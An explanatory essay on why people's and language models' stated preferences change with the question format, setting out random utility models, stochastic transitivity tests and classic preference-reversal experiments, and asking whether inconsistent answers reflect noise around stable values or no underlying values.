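# When answers change with the format: noise around stable values, or no underlying values

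## What it means for answers to disagree across formats

Psychologists, economists and pollsters learn what people value mostly by asking them, and the answer can depend on how they ask. People may rank the same two options differently when they choose between them, price them or rate them on a scale. Researchers have found the same problem in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For both people and models, researchers disagree about whether there are stable values that each way of asking measures with some error, or no stable values, so that the question itself produces the answer.

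Suppose a person is offered two bets. One gives a 90% chance of $10 and the other a 30% chance of $30, so both pay $9 on average. When asked which she would rather play, she picks the safer bet. But when asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each, she says $8 for the safer bet and $11 for the riskier one. Psychologists call this pattern a preference reversal.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report a similar case with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model. They asked it to compare saving the life of a person from one country with saving someone from another. Its answers gave a ranking of the countries when the scale had no neutral option, but it treated them all as equal when the scale included "No preference".

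### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "someone prefers X to Y". A person who is indifferent ranks X and Y equally, which differs from having no ranking of them. For example, she may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, but it would be odd to conclude that she finds them equally bad. Her preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, she either prefers one or is indifferent. A person who ticks "No preference" could be indifferent or could have no ranking of the options.

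"Value" is a looser word than "preference." Gregory, in *Choices and Preferences*, observes that economists use it to mean something they can ultimately express in dollars, psychologists a combination of cognitive and emotional processes, and most other people that a thing matters to them. In the dispute over formats, a value is how much something matters to the respondent, however the question is asked, and it is supposed to underlie the respondent's preferences. A person can have values without having a preference on a specific question. Fischhoff (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argues that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. Someone who cares about both clean rivers and low taxes may never have considered a $40 river levy until a pollster brings it up.

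A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. If the numbers are only meant to record the order of preference, their size is arbitrary, so 3, 2 and 1 represent the same order as 100, 7 and 0. Such a function can exist only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If she preferred C to A instead, A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

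Many economists treat transitivity as a condition of rationality too, and the best-known argument for it is the money pump. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes, can trade her way round the circle. After three trades she holds the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer. (The argument assumes that she keeps on paying, whatever she has already lost.)

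An elicitation format is how people are asked for a value: as a choice between two options, a price, a rating, a ranking or free text. It includes the wording and answer options. Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference order. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (2006) explain that, for the two bets, this means anyone who prefers bet A to bet B should also set a higher minimum selling price on A.

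Two questions are equivalent if someone with a fixed ranking would have no reason to answer them differently. Khan and colleagues asked models "How important is religion in your life?" with the options running from "Very important" to "Not at all important", and then with the order reversed. It is hard to see why someone with a settled view would answer these two versions differently. Their two scales for comparing lives are less clearly equivalent, because only one has a midpoint, and a respondent who is indifferent has no truthful answer on the other.

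Answers can satisfy transitivity without satisfying procedure invariance, and the reverse. The bettor's prices must be transitive, because amounts of money can always be ranked from smallest to largest. Her choices may be transitive too. If they are, each set of answers fits a utility function perfectly, but the two functions disagree. A set of answers is coherent if some single utility function fits all of them, so coherence within one format shows little about the answers another format would produce.

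### Noise and format effects

Answers also vary within one format. Noise is variation with no systematic direction, so it averages out over repetitions. A format effect is a systematic shift that the format causes, and repeating the question in that format does not remove it.

Suppose a man rates how much a clean river matters to him, from 0 to 100, on ten days. On five of them the printed scale runs from 0 to 100, and on the other five it runs from 100 to 0.

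| Scale | Five ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Runs up from 0 | 58, 63, 60, 55, 64 | 60 |
| Runs down from 100 | 68, 73, 70, 65, 74 | 70 |

The scatter within each row is noise, and the ten-point gap between the rows is a format effect. With real data, one would first check that the gap wasn't due to chance, since there are so few ratings. Each rating can be written as v + f + e, where v is his value, f is the shift due to the format and e is the noise. Averaging reduces e but leaves f unchanged. If noise typically shifts a single rating by 4 points, it typically shifts the average of 100 independent ratings by 4/√100 = 0.4 points, and the average of 10,000 by 0.04. After 10,000 ratings on each scale, the averages would still be ten points apart, and chance could no longer explain the gap.

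All those ratings also wouldn't show which average is right. His value could be 60, with the descending scale adding ten points, or 70, with the ascending scale subtracting ten. Pooling the two formats gives 65, which is his value only if the two shifts cancel. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) pool in this way when they show a language model each pair of options in both orders and combine the answers. This is a sensible precaution, but it deals only with the effect of option order.

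Someone with no v could give the same ten ratings if each scale prompted a separate number, and the formula would fit those ratings just as well.

### Five explanations of an inconsistency

The mildest explanation is random error around one value. The bettor finds the two bets about equally good, but her judgement varies, and this time her choice favoured one bet and her prices favoured the other. Tomorrow she might contradict herself in the opposite direction. If random error is the only cause, asking her more often and averaging her answers would resolve the disagreement.

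Systematic distortion of one value is harder to correct. Perhaps naming a price in dollars draws her attention to the $30 prize, so she overprices the riskier bet every time even though she consistently prefers the safer one. She still has a single ranking, but one of the two formats distorts it, and it is hard to tell which. With GPT-4o, either scale could be the source of the distortion. The one without a midpoint could make an empty habit look like a ranking of countries, while the one with a midpoint could hide a real ranking by offering an easy neutral answer.

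On the stable-value reading, one set of values lies behind the answers, and inconsistency comes from random error or systematic distortion in measuring or expressing those values. *Knowing What You Want*, a 1988 book chapter on measuring unsettled values, calls a version of this view "an article of faith" among students of judgment. In that version, people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, careful questioning can draw them out, and the method of asking is neutral. Anyone who explains inconsistency by systematic distortion still assumes that people have these opinions, but no longer assumes that the method is neutral.

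A person's values may also be stable but relative to context. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks prefers one or the other depending on whether she wants to light a fire or build a shelter. She isn't inconsistent if her choice changes with her purpose. The bettor might similarly care about a likely win when she is about to play and about a good bargain when she is about to sell. Both of her answers would then be correct, and the experimenter would be wrong to treat the questions as equivalent.

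The explanation that values are stable but depend on context can fit any pattern of answers if each format counts as its own context. To explain anything, it has to name the feature of the situation that matters and predict the answer in a new format that shares that feature. Otherwise, "stable relative to the wording of the question" is hard to tell apart from having no stable value.

Another possibility is that a person has several competing value orders. Someone choosing a design for a building may rank the options differently by cost, beauty and fire safety. Philosophers call these rankings partial preferences, and the ranking all things considered a total preference. Combining partial preferences can produce a cycle even when each one is consistent. If she ranks three designs, from best to worst, as A, B, C by cost, B, C, A by beauty, and C, A, B by safety, then A beats B on two of the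 three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Her preferences are therefore cyclic if she follows the majority of her reasons. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Steedman and Krause that no rule for combining partial preferences can meet four seemingly plausible conditions and also yield a complete and transitive total ranking.

If nothing fixes how the different rankings combine, the format can determine which one decides the answer. Choosing between bets might bring out a ranking by the chance of winning, while naming a price might bring out a ranking by the size of the prize. GPT-4o might likewise have learned from its training both a principle that all lives count equally and a set of associations that favour some countries over others. Unlike in cases of distortion, neither answer is mistaken, because there is no single underlying ranking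 to misreport.

The remaining explanation is the no-value reading, on which the question produces the answer and no format-independent value lies behind it. *Knowing What You Want* argues that when people do not know what they want, the method of asking can become a major force in shaping the values they express. It can confuse them into answering randomly, hint at a correct answer, or make their opinions look clearer and more extreme than they are. Answers can therefore be consistent even if there is no value behind them. A question that hints strongly enough will get the same reply every time, and a researcher who used only that question would see what looks like a very firm value.

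Context-relative values and competing orders lie between the two readings. Both explanations allow that something stable underlies the answers, but deny that it is a single ranking that every format measures imperfectly. Different explanations can also apply to the same person on different matters. Someone may have a firm view on whether she likes coffee and no view on a river levy. The published positions on language models are close to one reading or the other. Mazeika and colleagues hold that coherent value systems have emerged in the models. Khan and colleagues regard the models' outputs as largely constructed in response to how the question is asked, though they allow that a model's preferences may be stable in some circumstances.

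### Asking a language model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer questions as an assistant. Given a prompt, which is the text a user or researcher submits, the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is finished.

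Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program draws an answer. Suppose a researcher asks for "A" or "B" and the network gives A 70% and B 30%. At temperature 1 the program uses those probabilities unchanged, so a thousand repetitions produce about 700 A's. At temperature 0.5 the odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, so A comes up about 84% of the time. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely continuation, so the answer is A every time or very nearly, because small irregularities in computation can still change a reply. A model that gave A only 51% would produce the same result. Khan and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for most of their experiments and to 1 for the comparison of lives, to match the conditions used by Mazeika and colleagues.

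Model scale means the size of the network and the amount of text and computation used to train it. Companies often don't publish these figures, so researchers may rank models by a test score instead. Mazeika and colleagues use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects.

Answering a question does not change a language model's parameters. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software includes the earlier exchanges in the prompt. If a researcher leaves them out, she can ask the same question thousands of times, and each reply is a fresh draw from the same probabilities. Human subjects can't be sampled this way because they remember their last answer, they get bored, and some try to look consistent. Researchers can therefore easily measure the noise in a language model's answers and average it away, but even ten thousand replies to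 one prompt give a precise figure only for that prompt.

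## The economists' model of true preference plus noise

Economists and psychologists have worked out one of the five explanations, random error around a single value, in more detail than the others. Their random utility model gives each option a fixed average utility and adds a random amount each time the respondent considers it. She then picks the option with the higher total.

### From utilities to choice rates

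Suppose a woman is choosing between a mountain trek, a lake cottage and a week at home. Call any two of these options x and y, and their average utilities to her μx and μy. On a given day, x is worth μx + εx to her and y is worth μy + εy, where the ε's are random and average zero. Between the two, she picks x if μx + εx is larger than μy + εy, that is, if εy − εx is smaller than μx − μy. How often she picks x depends on the gap between the averages and on how much the random parts vary.

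If the random parts are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with standard deviations σx and σy, then εy − εx is also normal. Variances of independent quantities add, so its standard deviation is √(σx² + σy²). This gives

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. If the trek, the cottage and home have averages of 2, 1 and 0 and all the standard deviations are 1, she picks the trek over the cottage 76% of the time, the cottage over home 76% of the time, and the trek over home 92% of the time.

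The formula comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). People comparing things like handwriting specimens judged the same pair differently on different occasions, so Thurstone concluded that the excellence they perceived in each specimen must fluctuate. His full law also allows the fluctuations to be correlated. For example, a judge in a generous mood may see both specimens as better than usual. The formula above is the case with no correlation.

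The Bradley-Terry form uses a different curve for the noise, the Gumbel distribution, which makes the formula simpler:

P(x over y) = e^μx / (e^μx + e^μy).

The odds of x over y are then e^(μx − μy), so odds multiply along a chain. Someone who picks A over B at 3 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1 should pick A over C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this form in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it in 1929 to rate chess players. The psychologist Duncan Luce developed a general theory of probabilistic choice in 1959, and the economist Daniel McFadden derived the formula for many options from utility maximisation in 1974. McFadden applied it to choices such as whether to travel by car or bus. Researchers now also fit models of this family to the choices language models make.

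People also press the wrong button or stop paying attention, so researchers add a lapse rate λ, which economists often call a tremble. With probability λ the respondent picks either option with equal probability, and otherwise she answers as before. If p is her choice rate without lapses, the observed rate is (1 − λ)p + λ/2. With a 10% lapse rate, even an option she would otherwise always choose gets only 95% of her choices. Random lapses like these pull every rate towards 50% but never past it. Lapses in a fixed direction can reverse the apparent preference. If the trek is always on the right and she presses the left button whenever her attention wanders, a 40% lapse rate lowers her rate of choosing the trek over the cottage from 76% to 46%, so she appears to prefer the cottage.

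### What the model rules out

The random utility model allows inconsistent answers but limits the pattern they can take. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time too. The strong version requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies a condition between them, moderate stochastic transitivity, which in essence requires A to beat C more often than the smaller of the two rates. If those rates are 60% and 80%, A should beat C at least 50% of the time under the weak version, more than 60% under the moderate one and at least 80% under the strong one.

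If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, the strong version must hold. Every pair is then equally noisy, so a bigger gap between averages always means a higher choice rate. The gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, so it is at least as big as either.

This argument fails if some options are noisier than others. Suppose the averages are still 2, 1 and 0, but the woman has never been on a trek, so her feelings about it vary widely from day to day. The standard deviation is 3 for the trek, but only 0.1 for the cottage and 0.1 for home.

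| Pair | Gap between averages | Standard deviation of the difference | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trek over cottage | 1 | 3.00 | 63% |
| Cottage over home | 1 | 0.14 | 100% |
| Trek over home | 2 | 3.00 | 75% |

Strong transitivity would require her to pick the trek over home essentially every time, but she does so only 75% of the time. A researcher who used strong transitivity to test for a stable ranking would conclude that she has none, even though one fixed ranking generated all her answers.

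Her rates still satisfy the weak version, and the moderate one, since 75% is more than 63%. He and Natenzon show that Thurstone's model satisfies moderate transitivity whatever the variances, and even if the noise is correlated, so long as no two options fluctuate in perfect step. The gap between the averages of A and C is exactly the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. The standard deviation of a difference behaves like a distance, so the one for A and C is at most the sum of the other two. The comparison of A with C therefore can't be less clear than both of the others.

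Real choices often violate the strong version while satisfying the moderate one. In an experiment by Tversky and Russo that He and Natenzon describe, prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. They split 50–50 between the two equal ones, so strong transitivity would require 85% in both comparisons. The rectangles' areas didn't depend on the inmates' answers, so the failure clearly came from how hard the comparisons were.

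A story attributed to the statistician Leonard Savage illustrates the same point about preferences. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony, and still can't decide when a bell is added to the bicycle. But the child immediately picks a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one. The child's doubts about bicycles apply equally to both, so they cancel out in that comparison.

All of this depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose three dice each have three equally likely faces: 2, 4 and 9 on the first, 1, 6 and 8 on the second, and 3, 5 and 7 on the third. Each averages 5, yet the first beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. If three options had utilities like these, their averages would be stable and their noise would average zero, but more often than not the first would be chosen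 over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

### Cycles in the answers

A woman who picks the trek over the cottage, the cottage over home and home over the trek has given cyclic answers. This doesn't refute the random utility model. With the rates in the table and fresh noise for each question, she would give these answers in about 16% of runs through the three questions (63% × 100% × 25%).

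Repetition helps, but it needs to be extensive when the rates are close to 50%. If someone's true rate for A over C is 60%, there is about a one in eight chance that she picks C more often in 20 trials. The most famous evidence for intransitive preferences, an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969, used 20 trials per pair. Eight students chose repeatedly among five gambles, and Tversky concluded that people could have cyclic preferences. According to Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, a later reanalysis with the correct statistical test found that only one of his violations of weak transitivity was significant. (A Bayesian reanalysis by another group favoured Tversky's conclusion, though Regenwetter and colleagues object that it left out the kind of model they prefer.)

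A person's choices can form a real majority cycle, one that more data would confirm, even if the person never had a cyclic preference. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a student who lets his advisor choose where to meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking on any given day is transitive. Her overall rates violate weak transitivity because they mix the three days' rankings.

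Mixing rankings can't produce every pattern, however. For any three options x, y and z, the rates must satisfy the triangle inequality, P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1. Someone who ranks x above y and y above z must at that moment rank x above z, so if the first two happen often, the third can't be rare. The advisor's rates give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which just satisfies the inequality. Another advisor in the story picks the first place over the second 90% of the time, the second over the third 90%, and the first over the third 70%. He looks much more rational and satisfies weak transitivity, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings could have produced his choices.

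Every random utility model must satisfy this test, because each draw of utilities ranks the options. Regenwetter and colleagues applied the general form of the condition to 107 existing data sets that pooled choices across people. Twelve fell outside what mixtures of rankings allow, but only four did so significantly, about as many as expected by chance. They take this as evidence that preferences are generally transitive. It is weaker evidence for a single stable ranking, because the advisor's choices would also pass the test.

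Passing a test may also just mean that there were too few data to fail it. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore reverses the usual procedure by assuming that weak transitivity fails and accepting it only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. A researcher who wants to claim that one ranking lies behind a set of choices should prefer this test, because it requires evidence for that claim.

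### When the noise can explain anything

For three options, we can calculate how much each version of the model rules out. Suppose the three choice rates could be any numbers from 0 to 100%, with all combinations equally likely. The table shows what share of combinations would pass each test.

| Assumption about the noise | Test the rates must pass | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with the same distribution for every option | Strong transitivity | 25% |
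| Normal, with a separate variance for each option | Moderate transitivity | 50% |
| Any random parts at all | Triangle inequality | 67% |
| One ranking, with an error rate below 50% on each pair | Weak transitivity | 75% |

With three options, a respondent whose choice rates were picked at random would usually look as if she had one noisy ranking. Adding options makes the tests harder to pass, and specifying the exact shape of the noise does so even more. In the Bradley-Terry model, for example, two of the three rates determine the third.

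In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a study of moral choices, all 28 participants fitted a model in which their choices were noisy reflections of a single transitive preference. But the model performed poorly when the researchers set tighter limits on the error rates. Regenwetter and colleagues call a theory that allows error rates near 50% unsatisfying. If someone "prefers" A to B but picks B 49% of the time, the preference explains almost nothing about her choices.

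The problem gets worse with more than one format. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) consider a person who values a lottery at a fixed amount but makes errors in both choosing and pricing, with a different distribution of errors for each. They prove that if the errors only have to average zero, any combination of choice and pricing rates is possible.

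Suppose a lottery's true value to a man is $9, so he should prefer a sure $10. When he chooses between them, the lottery feels worth $11 to him 80% of the time and $1 the other 20%. When he prices it, he says $8.50 80% of the time and $11 the other 20%, so both sets of values average $9. He picks the lottery over the $10 in 80% of his choices but prices it below $10 in 80% of his valuations. His preferences would clearly seem to depend on the question.

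O'Donoghue and colleagues rule this out by assuming symmetric errors, so overvaluing the lottery by $2 is as likely as undervaluing it by $2. The rates at which he favors the $10 over the lottery in choices and in prices must then fall on the same side of 50%. They needn't be equal, because one format may be noisier than the other. So rates of 60% in choices and 90% in prices are compatible with one stable value, but rates of 40% and 60% over enough repetitions aren't.

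This test requires repeated answers from the same person, but most experiments have only group totals. Suppose six of ten people prefer a safe bet to a risky one. They always price the safe bet higher, but they choose so carelessly that they pick it only 55% of the time. The other four always choose the risky bet and price it higher. The safe bet then wins 33% of the choices and 60% of the pricings, so the group appears to reverse its preference, although each person has one stable ranking and symmetric errors. Repeated answers are easy to collect from language models.

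Allowing bias as well as noise removes the remaining restrictions unless the bias is limited somehow. In the formula v + f + e, a shift f that is the same for every option can't change the order of the average ratings. But if each option can have its own shift in each format, the formula can fit any table of averages. The bettor who chose the safer bet but priced it at $8 and the riskier one at $11 might value them at $9.50 and $9, with pricing errors of −$1.50 and +$2. Her answers fit equally well with values of $12 and $5 and errors of −$4 and +$6.

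To make the claim of a stable value testable, a researcher therefore has to specify, before seeing the answers, which questions are equivalent, what shape the noise has, whether its size can differ between options or formats, and how many lapses she will accept. If she thinks a format is biased, she should estimate the bias on some options and use it to predict answers about others. She also needs more observed rates than adjustable numbers. Thurstone counted both for his own law and found that the problem would be "insoluble" with a separate correlation for every pair, because each new comparison would add an unknown. With one correlation for all pairs, five options give ten rates and nine unknowns, which leaves one rate to test the model with.

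Even then, as O'Donoghue and colleagues stress, a failed test may mean that preferences aren't stable or that the assumptions about noise were false. But if a researcher loosens those assumptions after each failure, eventually no answer could count against the claim that preferences are stable.

### What the average utility stands for

Statistically, μ is only a number that helps to summarise choice rates, though the word "utility" encourages people to read it as what the respondent really wants. Chess ratings, which are not preferences, come from the same kind of formula. Thurstone likewise called his psychological scale "at best an artificial construct".

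Economists and psychologists disagree about where the randomness comes from. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) explains that psychologists treated an individual's choices as inherently probabilistic, while McFadden treated them as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst doesn't know. If 63% of commuters with the same income and the same journey take the bus, each of them may take it 63% of the time, or 63% may always take it and the rest never do. In the second case, the average utility describes the group and may not match any commuter's preferences.

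The size of μ is also easy to misread. Choice rates depend only on the gap between averages relative to the noise, so averages of 2, 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give the same rates as averages of 20, 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. Someone offered $100 or $99 will almost always take the $100, so the model assigns the two a large gap in utility relative to the noise, even though the extra dollar hardly matters to her. Thurstone showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* that equal rates can also come from unequal gaps. In his example, judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B just as often, but the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B, because the judges' impressions of C vary more.

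A good fit therefore gives only limited support to the stable-value reading. It shows that one set of numbers predicts the answers in the formats tested, but answers with no underlying value could fit just as well, as with the river ratings. Calling μ her true preference is a further claim that needs evidence beyond the choices used to estimate μ.

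## Choosing versus pricing: whether human preference reversals are noise

If a person's choices and prices both come from the same values, they should rank two bets in the same order, apart from noise, so comparing the two formats can give evidence that choices alone can't. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) designed pairs of bets that they expected people to rank one way when choosing and the other way when pricing.

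In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average. In earlier work, the two psychologists had found that people choose mainly by the chance of winning but set prices mainly by the amounts at stake, so they expected many people to choose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the riskier one.

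### Why the reversals did not look like noise

In the first of their three experiments, 173 students chose from each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the second, 66 students named the highest price they would pay. The bets in both experiments were imaginary. The third experiment had only 14 students, but they played the bets for money on a roulette wheel and gave every answer three times. Before each final answer, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier ones and invited them to reconsider.

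These 14 students also had a reason to state honest prices. After a student named his price, a spin of the wheel set a counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the counteroffer. Otherwise he played the bet. Naming a price other than what the bet was worth to him could only lose him a good sale or commit him to a bad one.

The table shows how often the students' prices contradicted their choices.

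| Experiment | Of choices of the safer bet, share where the riskier bet got the higher price | Of choices of the riskier bet, share where the safer bet got the higher price |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

The reversals went mostly in one direction, but noise can produce that pattern. Suppose everyone prefers the safer bet and always chooses it, but 30% of the time they price the riskier one higher by mistake. Every reversal would go in the expected direction, but the safer bet would get the higher price 70% of the time. In the first experiment, it got the higher price only 12% of the time, although students chose it 51% of the time.

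Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether any amount of error could produce these figures. They assumed that a share p of answers came from a true preference for the safer bet, that choices misreported the true preference at one fixed rate, and that prices misreported it at another. Call the observed shares of answers a (safer bet favoured in both formats), b (safer bet chosen, riskier bet priced higher), c (riskier bet chosen, safer bet priced higher) and d (riskier bet favoured in both). The error rates cancel out, which leaves

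p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c).

In the first experiment the shares were 8.5%, 42.5%, 3.1% and 45.9%, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, the value it reaches when p is one half. The other two experiments also gave values above that. Even if chance explains the excess and p is one half, the model requires both kinds of reversal to be equally common, and their shares were 42.5% and 3.1%. The authors concluded that unreliable answers could not be the only cause.

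### Economists try to remove the effect

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They suspected, among other things, that people had not taken imaginary bets seriously. They used the pairs of bets from the roulette experiment, with stakes in dollars, and paid one group a flat fee while the other played for real money.

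When the 44 students on a flat fee chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time, compared with about 10% for the opposite reversal. The figures were 70% and 13% among the 46 who played for money, so real stakes did not remove the effect. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* also reports reversals outside the laboratory, among casino patrons in Las Vegas, both for bets that gain money on average and for bets that lose it.

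Collins and James (2015) note that the preference reversal effect survived Grether and Plott's changes of method, but that Cox and Grether reduced it in 1996. Cox and Grether had people price bets in repeated auctions, and after five rounds the two kinds of reversal were about equally common. Practice may have helped people express values they already had, or they may have learned from the market what to bid. In the second case, their final prices would be weak evidence of the values they started with. Collins and James attribute reversals to both the response format and random choice.

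### Cyclic choices or mispriced bets

A reversal can look like a failure of transitivity. The bettor who chose the safer bet priced it at $8 and the riskier one at $11. If her prices are right, the riskier bet is as good to her as $11, and the safer bet is as good to her as $8. Since $11 is better than $8, transitivity implies that she prefers the riskier bet. Yet she chose the safer one, so her preferences seem to form a cycle.

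This reasoning assumes that she would be indifferent between the riskier bet and $11 if offered that choice. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested the assumption by adding a sure amount of money between the two prices, such as $9.50 for this bettor, and looking at how people chose between that amount and each bet. Each of the four possible results points to a different cause.

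| Riskier bet or $9.50? | Safer bet or $9.50? | Cause of the reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier bet | $9.50 | Cyclic choices | 10% |
| $9.50 | $9.50 | Riskier bet priced too high | 66% |
| Riskier bet | Safer bet | Safer bet priced too low | 6% |
| $9.50 | Safer bet | Both bets mispriced | 18% |

So only a tenth of the reversals involved cyclic choices. In 84% of them, people turned down the riskier bet for less money than they had said it was worth. Most reversals were therefore failures of procedure invariance, not of transitivity. (To call the riskier bet "overpriced" is to treat the choices as correct, which the results don't show.)

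Lichtenstein and Slovic had already suggested why prices for the riskier bet would be high. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. A 99% chance of $4 needs hardly any adjustment, but a 33% chance of $16 needs a large one, and many people don't adjust far enough. In the first experiment, selling prices for the riskier bets averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth. One student explained that choosing and pricing had given him "two different perspectives on the problem".

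Noise could also produce part of the pattern in the table. The researchers looked only at reversals, meaning cases where people priced the riskier bet above the sure amount and the safer bet below it. This selects people who happened to price the riskier bet too high or the safer one too low. If the noise were the same for both bets, these two errors should be about equally common, but overpricing the riskier bet was more than three times as common as underpricing the safer one. Noise could explain this difference only if it were larger for the riskier bet or had a long upper tail. That is conceivable, because someone might ask $10 for a bet that pays $16, but nobody would ask that much for a bet that pays at most $4.

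After the roulette experiment, the experimenter interviewed 11 of the students about their reversals and pressed them to resolve the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only when he showed them that their answers made them a money pump. With the bettor's prices, he could sell her the riskier bet for $11, swap it for the safer one, which she preferred, and buy that back for $8. The other two refused to change either answer and insisted that both reflected their feelings. The students who gave way may have been correcting mistakes, or they may have been yielding to the experimenter, whose comments became steadily more directive.

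### Group rates that stable preferences allow

O'Donoghue and colleagues reopened the question in August 2026. They compare choices with valuations, meaning any answer that states the amount that would make two options equally good. If someone says that a 50% chance of $30 is worth $12 to her, her valuation favours a sure $14 over the bet. Earlier researchers usually checked whether a group's choices favoured the safer option as often as its valuations did, and treated any reliable difference as evidence against stable preferences.

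A person with a stable preference may still favor a bet at different rates when choosing and when pricing, because one format can be noisier. If errors are symmetric around that preference, the person's two rates stay on the same side of 50%, with the noisier format usually closer to 50%. A group's two rates, however, can fall on opposite sides. Suppose 60% of people prefer the safe bet and 40% prefer the risky one.

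| Group | Chooses the safe bet | Values the safe bet more |
|---|---|---|
| 60% who prefer the safe bet | 95% | 55% |
| 40% who prefer the risky bet | 45% | 5% |
| Everyone | 75% | 35% |

Everyone in this example has a stable preference, but the example works only if people's error rates depend on which bet they prefer. Those who prefer the safe bet make more errors when valuing the bets, and those who prefer the risky one make more errors when choosing between them.

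O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which pairs of group rates are possible under different assumptions. With symmetric errors alone, the two rates can differ by up to 50 percentage points, which allows three quarters of all pairs. If people's noise is also unrelated to their preferences, about two thirds of all pairs are allowed, and the example above is ruled out. If preferences are also spread symmetrically around the group's average, the group behaves like one noisy person and both rates must be on the same side of 50%, which allows half of all pairs.

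They then checked two sets of existing data. The first had 323 earlier experiments. Of these, 314 came from Lu's meta-analysis of preference reversals, from which they kept only experiments whose numbers they could confirm in the original studies. The other nine compared single choices with choices in a list. The second set had 424 experiments from two recent studies by McGranaghan and colleagues, in which the same people gave both choices and valuations. By the usual standard, both sets appear to count against stable preferences. People chose the safer option more often than their valuations favoured it in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the recent ones, and a two-sided test rejects equal rates in 67% and 55% respectively.

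The weaker requirements give a very different result. In the next table, "clearly outside" means unlikely to be due to chance by the usual 5% standard.

| Assumptions, besides stable preferences | Earlier experiments outside the possible range | Clearly outside | Recent experiments outside the possible range | Clearly outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 11% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Symmetric noise unrelated to preferences | 16% | 9% | 4% | 0.5% |
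| The same, with symmetric preferences | 45% | 20% | 23% | 12% |

Even under the strictest assumptions, at least 80% of experiments are compatible with stable preferences. But the tests are easy to pass. If the two group rates were unrelated random numbers, half of all pairs would satisfy the strictest condition, and 55% of the earlier experiments satisfied it.

Noise may also explain why the differences usually go in the same direction. In the recent data, choices were about twice as variable as valuations, so choice rates should be closer to 50% than the valuations imply. In 70% of the individual comparisons, the experimenters had set the amounts so that the average valuation favoured the riskier option. The valuations in those cases implied that people would choose the safe option less than half the time, and the extra noise in choices would raise that rate towards 50%. People would then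 seem more cautious when choosing, even if the format had no effect on how much risk they wanted to take.

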